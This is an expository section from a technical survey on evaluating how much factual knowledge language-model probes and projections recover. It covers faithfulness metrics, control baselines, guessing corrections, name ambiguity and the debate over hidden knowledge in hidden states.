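Suppose a model names the countries of 100 cities and gets 60 right. A projection from its hidden states gives the same answer as the model for 80 of the 100 cities, so its faithfulness is 80%. That doesn't settle how many of the 60 correct facts it recovers. The 20 disagreements could all fall on cities that the model got right, which leaves 40 recovered facts, or all on cities that it got wrong, which leaves 60. The match with the graph varies even more, because the projection may give the gold object where the model does not:

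| Where the 20 disagreements fall | Model's correct facts recovered | Correct where the model is wrong | Match with the graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the model's right answers | 40 | 0 | 40% |
| On its wrong answers, with another wrong object instead | 60 | 0 | 60% |
| On its wrong answers, with the gold object instead | 60 | 20 | 80% |

Reporting both scores narrows the range. If the projection also matches the graph on 70 cities, it must have recovered at least 55 of the model's correct facts, and 10 to 15 of its matches are for cities that the model got wrong. Those 10 to 15 might be facts that the model stores but does not output, or they might be lucky guesses, which are more likely if the relation has few possible objects. If there are only two, the projection is right whenever it disagrees with a wrong answer from the model.

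The count of recovered facts is exact when the model answers every question correctly. Rohweder and colleagues tested a linear relational embedding (LRE) on 22 countries whose capitals the model knew. The LRE gave the correct capital for 12 of them, recovering 55% of the facts.

### What a probe learns from its labels

A probe learns its task from training labels, so some of its score may come from the labels rather than the model. Suppose a probe names the right country for 70% of held-out cities. One control is to shuffle the countries among the training cities, retrain the probe and test it against the real countries of the held-out cities. The retrained probe can still learn which countries are common, and might score 20%.

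An untrained model with random weights is a stricter control. Its hidden states contain no facts about cities, but they differ from name to name, so a probe can still learn that cities starting with "São" tend to be in Brazil. If the probe scores 70% on the trained model and 35% on the untrained one, only the 35-point difference is evidence of something the model learned in training.

Neither control detects a probe that works out the answer from other information. If a city's hidden state encoded its latitude and longitude, a probe could learn from labels where the borders are and infer the country, even if the model never connected the city with its country. This may partly explain a result in *Revealing economic facts* (2025), where a linear model trained on hidden states and a few dozen labelled examples often estimated economic statistics better than the language model's text output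 did. The linear model could have learned from the labels how one statistic depends on others. It kept its advantage when it had labels only for other statistics, but it may have learned much the same thing from those.

Another control is to train the same probe on a different model's hidden states. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues, 2026) did this with Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, using probes that predict from the question alone whether a model will answer correctly. On factual questions, for two of the three models, a probe trained on another model's hidden states did about as well as one trained on the model's own. The probes may have been detecting which questions are hard for models in general, since pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions.

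Ashuach and colleagues then tested the probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. The model's own hidden states now had an advantage of about 5% on factual questions and none on mathematics. So hidden states contain some information specific to the model's own memory, but much less than a probe's raw accuracy suggests. The same test would suit projections, because a probe that could decode Llama's triples equally well from Gemma's hidden states would be weak evidence about what Llama in particular has stored.

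### Few possible answers and missing facts

Relations with few possible objects produce high scores from guessing. A simple correction is to measure what share of the possible improvement over guessing a method achieves:

$$\frac{\text{score} - \text{guessing}}{1 - \text{guessing}}$$

Christ and colleagues' compressed relation maps scored 42%, compared with 30% for always guessing the most common object, which is 17% of the possible improvement over guessing. Ravfogel and colleagues' probes scored 53% to 55%, compared with 14% to 18% for guessing, or roughly 45% of the possible improvement. Correcting for guessing widens the gap between the two methods from about 12 points to nearly 30.

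Missing facts in the reference graph lower the score instead. Suppose a projection lists 100 occupations for various people and 80 are true, but the graph records only three quarters of people's occupations. The projection will then appear to be right about 60 times. If the gaps are random, a worse projection with 40 true answers would score about 30, so the two would still be ranked correctly. Real gaps are unlikely to be random, because volunteers probably record more about famous people than about obscure ones. A projection that was unusually good at recovering obscure people's occupations would therefore lose the most. People can correct the score by checking a sample of the 40 unmatched occupations. If half the sample is true, the best estimate of the number of true answers returns to 80.

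Another option is to use only relations where gaps and guessing matter less. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) sorted 24 Wikidata relations by whether the object is hard to guess and whether there is a single, specific answer. Only five passed both tests. Capitals and countries failed because they are too easy to guess, and birthplaces failed because the answer can be a city, a region or a country. They also dropped questions with more than one recorded answer, and had a language model flag recorded answers of the wrong type, such as a spouse who is not a person. With these restrictions, the results cover a narrow part of the graph and leave out classes altogether.

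Even with a complete graph, a correct answer may be written differently from the recorded one. Gekhman and colleagues sampled many answers to each question and compared exact string matching with a language model acting as judge. String matching identified between 19% and 40% of the correct answers, depending on the relation, while the judge identified nearly all of them. However, up to 9% of the answers the judge accepted for a single relation were wrong. The sampled answers include rare variants of names, so string matching would miss fewer of a model's first choices, but a low score can still reflect spelling rather than missing knowledge.

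### First tokens and namesakes

Studies of LREs usually check only the first token of the answer, which can overstate how much knowledge the LREs recover. When Rohweder and colleagues asked OLMo-3-7B where 91 people had studied, the first token of its answer was "University" for 54 of them. A map that returned "University" for everyone would be 59% faithful without recovering where anyone studied.

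Universities are an extreme case, but the problem also affects people's names. When the relation is a person's mother, 61% of the distinct objects share their first token with another object, and for fathers 58% do. The share is above 25% in six of the 47 relations in the LRE dataset. Scoring complete names would fix this, but an LRE outputs a vector trained to predict one token, and that vector may not contain the rest of the name.

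Obscure people can also be confused with better-known namesakes. The dataset lists Rolf Thommessen as an actor, but the top word in Rohweder and colleagues' entity lens was the beginning of "whistleblowing", apparently because of a Norwegian law firm called Thommessen. For the actor Barry Sobel, the lens gave "Jewish", "Israel" and "Holocaust", which fit the Brazilian rabbi Henry Sobel. Similarly, for a star catalogued as "rho01 Cnc", the lens gave "machining" and "manufacturing", since CNC is also a type of machine tool.

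In these cases, the projection may accurately read a hidden state that represents the wrong entity. Scoring it against the graph counts this as a projection error, although the mistake happened earlier, when the model resolved the name. Scoring it against the model's own answer may count it as a success. To separate projection errors from name-resolution errors, researchers would first have to check which entity the model associates with each name.

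The problem can be hard with prompts too. In an old benchmark, Mruthyunjaya and colleagues paired well-known entities with lesser-known ones of similar name and asked for the same fact about each. GPT-4 got both right in 6% of the pairs where it got at least one right. The score is low partly because of the test's design. If two people have exactly the same name, the prompts are identical and the model can't tell which one is meant.

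### Do models hold facts they do not state?

In the opening example, the projection was right about some cities that the model got wrong. If this happens more often than chance would explain, the model may have hidden knowledge. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025) found in *Language Models Know More Than They Show* that probes on hidden states could detect errors in a model's answers better than existing methods, though the probes generalised only between tasks that needed similar skills. But a model could represent that it is unsure who wrote a book without having stored the author, so detecting an error doesn't show that the model knows the right answer.

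Gekhman and colleagues therefore defined knowledge as the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. Let $A$ be the set of right answers to a question, $B$ the set of plausible wrong ones, and $S$ any method that scores an answer using the model. Then

$$K = \frac{1}{|A|\,|B|}\sum_{a\in A}\sum_{b\in B} \mathbb{1}\,[S(a) > S(b)]$$

is the share of pairs in the right order. The model has hidden knowledge if some score based on its hidden states gives a clearly higher average $K$ than every score based on its output probabilities.

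One of their questions asks which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, so the name is misleading. In a simplified set of six candidates, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses" are right and four others are wrong, which gives eight pairs. This is how Gemma 2 9B ranked them:

| Score | Pairs in the right order | $K$ |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of generating the answer | 3 | 0.375 |
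| The same, corrected for length | 2 | 0.25 |
| Probability of judging the answer correct when asked | 5 | 0.625 |
| Probe on hidden states | 8 | 1 |

In the full study, Gekhman and colleagues tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers and added the recorded one if it was missing. They trained the probe, a linear classifier, on 2,000 other questions that the model could answer. For each of these, the training data included the model's own correct answer and a wrong answer sampled at a high temperature, a setting that makes unlikely outputs more common.

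The probe had a higher average $K$ than the best output score did for every model and relation. The relative difference averaged 40%, which would be an increase from 0.5 to 0.7, and ranged from 14% for Llama 3 8B to 57% for Gemma. In 7.2% of questions, the probe ranked the recorded answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had not produced a right answer in 1,000 attempts.

That last figure, 7.2%, is well above chance. The spouse questions had roughly 250 distinct candidates each, so a random ranking would put the recorded answer first less than 1% of the time. But the recorded answers came from Wikidata, while the others came from the model, and the probe may have learned to rank complete, conventional names above the odder ones that appear in 1,000 samples. A simple control would be to insert the recorded answer to a different question, such as someone else's spouse. If the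 probe often ranked that first too, the 7.2% would be mostly an artefact.

The practical gain was also small. The answer with the highest probe score was correct 23.7% of the time, compared with 21.2% for the model's ordinary answer and 22.3% for the most probable sampled answer. When the candidates always included the recorded answer, the probe's top choice was correct 32.0% of the time.

### The case against hidden knowledge

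Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, seem to find even more hidden knowledge on multiple-choice tests. From 50 questions with known answers, they computed

$$\delta \propto \text{mean}_i\Big[h(q_i, a_i) - \text{mean}_w\, h(q_i, w)\Big]$$

where $h(q_i, a_i)$ is the hidden state after question $i$ and its right answer, and $w$ runs over the wrong options. On a new question, they picked the option whose hidden state had the largest dot product with $\delta$. On a set of school science questions called ARC-Challenge, this raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 48% to 80%. On TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, Llama 3.1 8B went from 29% to 80%.

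These improvements depend on how the researchers scored the model's own answers. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) describes two common methods. In cloze scoring, the model gets the question with one option at a time, and the option with the highest probability counts as its answer. In lettered scoring, the prompt lists all the options with letters, and the model chooses a letter. The 48% and 29% figures come from cloze scoring, where the model cannot compare the options.

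Armstrong and colleagues used only cloze scoring as an output baseline, which doesn't show the models all the answer options. If the models did much better when shown the options, they would be able to state some of the apparently hidden knowledge when asked that way. TruthfulQA is also a poor test for hidden facts, because a direction fitted to 50 of its questions can learn how its right answers differ in style from popular misconceptions. In the three smallest models, a direction fitted to science questions improved TruthfulQA scores by only 5 to 13 points, compared with 38 to 45 points for one fitted to TruthfulQA itself.

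The studies by Armstrong's and Gekhman's groups differ in almost every respect that matters:

| | Gekhman and colleagues | Armstrong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Hard-to-guess Wikidata facts | Multiple-choice benchmarks |
| Wrong answers | Sampled from the model | Supplied by the test |
| Measure | Share of answer pairs in the right order | Share of questions with the right option first |
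| Labels for the hidden states | 2,000 questions | 50 questions |
| Strongest output baseline | Judging one answer at a time | Probability of each option, corrected for length |

The baseline is probably the most important difference. Gekhman and colleagues also tested the length-corrected probability, but asking the model to judge each answer worked better for every model and relation. That stronger baseline is the main reason Llama's gap was as small as 14%. However, their definition requires the hidden states to beat every possible output score, and they could test only three. Asking the model to compare candidates in pairs might shrink the gaps further. This would also fit the definition of $K$, and it could be used with 250 candidates, which are too many to rank with one lettered list.

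A baseline in which the model picks a lettered option would also have limits, because recognising the right answer in a list is easier than producing it. A model may do well on such questions about facts that it would never state unprompted. Armstrong and colleagues' method did not improve accuracy on open questions. When they used the science direction to choose among five generated answers to trivia questions, accuracy was 35.3%, compared with 36.0% for the model's ordinary answer. They attribute this to the different format of the answers.

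Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* that apparently hidden facts may be ones the right prompt would bring out, which would fit both sets of results. They tested this on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, using only prompts. A fact counts as encoded if the model can complete the original passage, or answer a question after reading the passage up to that point. It counts as known if the model answers four differently worded questions, two of which run in reverse, from object to subject. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95% to 98% of the facts but failed to recall 25% to 33% without step-by-step reasoning. Across models, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts encoded but not directly known.

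Part of this gap follows from the definitions, because a fact needs to pass only one of two tests to count as encoded but all four to count as known. If a model passed each test independently 90% of the time, it would encode 99% of the facts and know only 66%. The same arithmetic affects the comparison of popular and rare facts, for which Calderon and colleagues report a small difference in encoding and often more than 25 points in recall. If the pass rate on every test fell from 95% to 85%, encoding would drop by 2 points and knowledge by 29. Real tests of the same fact are not independent, so the effect should be smaller, but the gap still does not directly measure how much knowledge is inaccessible.

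Studies of error detection mostly find that hidden states add a little information beyond the prompt and output. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), hidden states improved predictions of whether an answer was correct by at most about 3 percentage points over prompt features, which was within the noise. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) found small but reliable gains over output-based signals, from 0.002 to 0.060 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Servedio et al. (2025) object that earlier work often relied on artificial true and false statements, which limits how well its findings apply to text that models write.

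There may also be errors that no probe can detect. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026) found in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that when a wrong answer draws on associations the model has learned about the subject, the model's hidden states largely overlap with those for correct answers.

There is good evidence that a model has stored more than its ordinary answers show, but much less evidence that it stores facts a probe can reach and no prompt can. A projection used to extract triples should therefore have to beat several well-designed prompts, including ones that let the model compare candidates, before its extra matches count as hidden knowledge.

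### Where in the graph the known facts are

An average score also doesn't show which parts of a graph a model has stored. Sahu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *A Graph Perspective to Probe Structural Patterns of Knowledge*, turned the triples of five knowledge graphs into statements and asked five models whether each was true. An entity's knowledgeability $k(v)$ is the share of its triples that the model labels true. Knowledgeability rose with degree, the number of triples an entity appears in, probably because well-connected entities also appear more often in training text. The trend was much weaker on T-REx, a graph drawn from Wikipedia, where even entities with few links tend to be well covered.

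Neighbouring entities also had similar scores, a pattern that Sahu and colleagues call knowledge homophily. They measure it as

$$H(v) = 1 - \frac{1}{|N(v)|}\sum_{u\in N(v)} |k(v) - k(u)|$$

where $N(v)$ is the set of entities linked to $v$. Most entities scored around 0.8. In a second study, *Knowledge Homophily in Large Language Models* (2025), they replaced each entity's neighbours with the same number of random entities, and homophily fell on every graph. Countries, for instance, formed a well-known region of T-REx, while historical football events and players formed a less well-known one.

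Neighbours have higher homophily than random pairs partly because the triple that links them counts towards both their scores. Suppose every entity has two triples and the model accepts half of all triples at random. Knowledge is not clustered in this case, yet homophily averages 0.75 for true neighbours and 0.625 for random pairs. The effect is weaker for entities with many triples, and excluding the shared triple from both scores would remove it.

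Homophily should make it possible to predict how much knowledge a model has stored about an entity without testing the model on that entity. Sahu and colleagues trained graph neural networks, which combine information from neighbouring nodes, on entities with known scores. On other entities, the networks' predictions were off by 0.13 to 0.24 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. A network that received only an arbitrary identifier for each entity, which gave it almost no information about new ones, was off by 0.16 to 0.30. On T-REx, using the neighbours reduced the error only from 0.19 to 0.16.

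The predictions were still useful for finding gaps. When Sahu and colleagues used them to choose 4,000 triples for further training, 61% of the chosen triples were ones the model did not recognise, compared with 54% for a random choice. Someone extracting a graph from a model could also use the predictions to decide which regions to check first.

Both studies score answers to prompts, not activations, so they do not show that neighbouring entities have similar hidden states or that a projection would recover more about well-connected entities. Merullo and colleagues' finding that linear maps work better for pairs that often appear together suggests that a projection would recover more about well-connected entities, but a direct test would compare its accuracy on entities of different degrees. All the statements were true according to the graph, so a model that always answered "True" would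 appear to know everything. Adding false statements would help distinguish knowledge from a tendency to agree.

### Which scores can be compared

The percentages in this literature have different zero points. The table shows what several of them measure and what a method can score without knowing anything about the particular subject:

| Score | What counts as success | Score without knowledge |
|---|---|---|
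| LAMA | The recorded object ranks first among about 21,000 words | 22%, from common objects |
| LRE faithfulness | The map gives the model's first token | Varies, 59% for universities |
| Procrustes precision at 50 | The right entity is among the nearest 50 of 4,000 | 1.25% |
| MIOE's Disentangle | The class changes and other facts stay the same | About 0.5, from changing nothing |
| Gekhman and colleagues' $K$ | A right answer ranks above a wrong one | 0.5, from random ranking |
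| Entity knowledgeability | The model accepts a true statement | 1, from always answering "True" |

A Procrustes precision of 65% and a Disentangle score of 0.67 are similar in size but measure different things. Papers also use the term "faithfulness" for different measures. Hernandez and colleagues computed it only on facts that the model got right, Rohweder and colleagues included facts it got wrong, and Christ and colleagues used the term for agreement with the recorded object.

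Comparisons are most reliable within one study, where every method is tested on the same model, facts and candidates. Examples are the inverted LRE against an ordinary classifier, learned subspaces against sparse autoencoders in MIOE, and the four ways of ranking answers in Gekhman and colleagues' experiment. The ranking of relations by how well they are recovered also seems to hold across studies, as it did for capitals and fathers, but differences of a few points between studies mean little.

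Prompt scores and projection scores for the same facts may not be comparable either. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) followed 230 facts through training and tested each with several tasks. Facts a model had learned to produce in one task often did not transfer to another, and different parameters supported the same fact in different tasks. If that holds generally, a model can use different weights to pass a true-or-false test on (Amsterdam, country, Netherlands) than to complete "Amsterdam is in the country of", and a projection fitted to one task could miss knowledge that the other task reveals.
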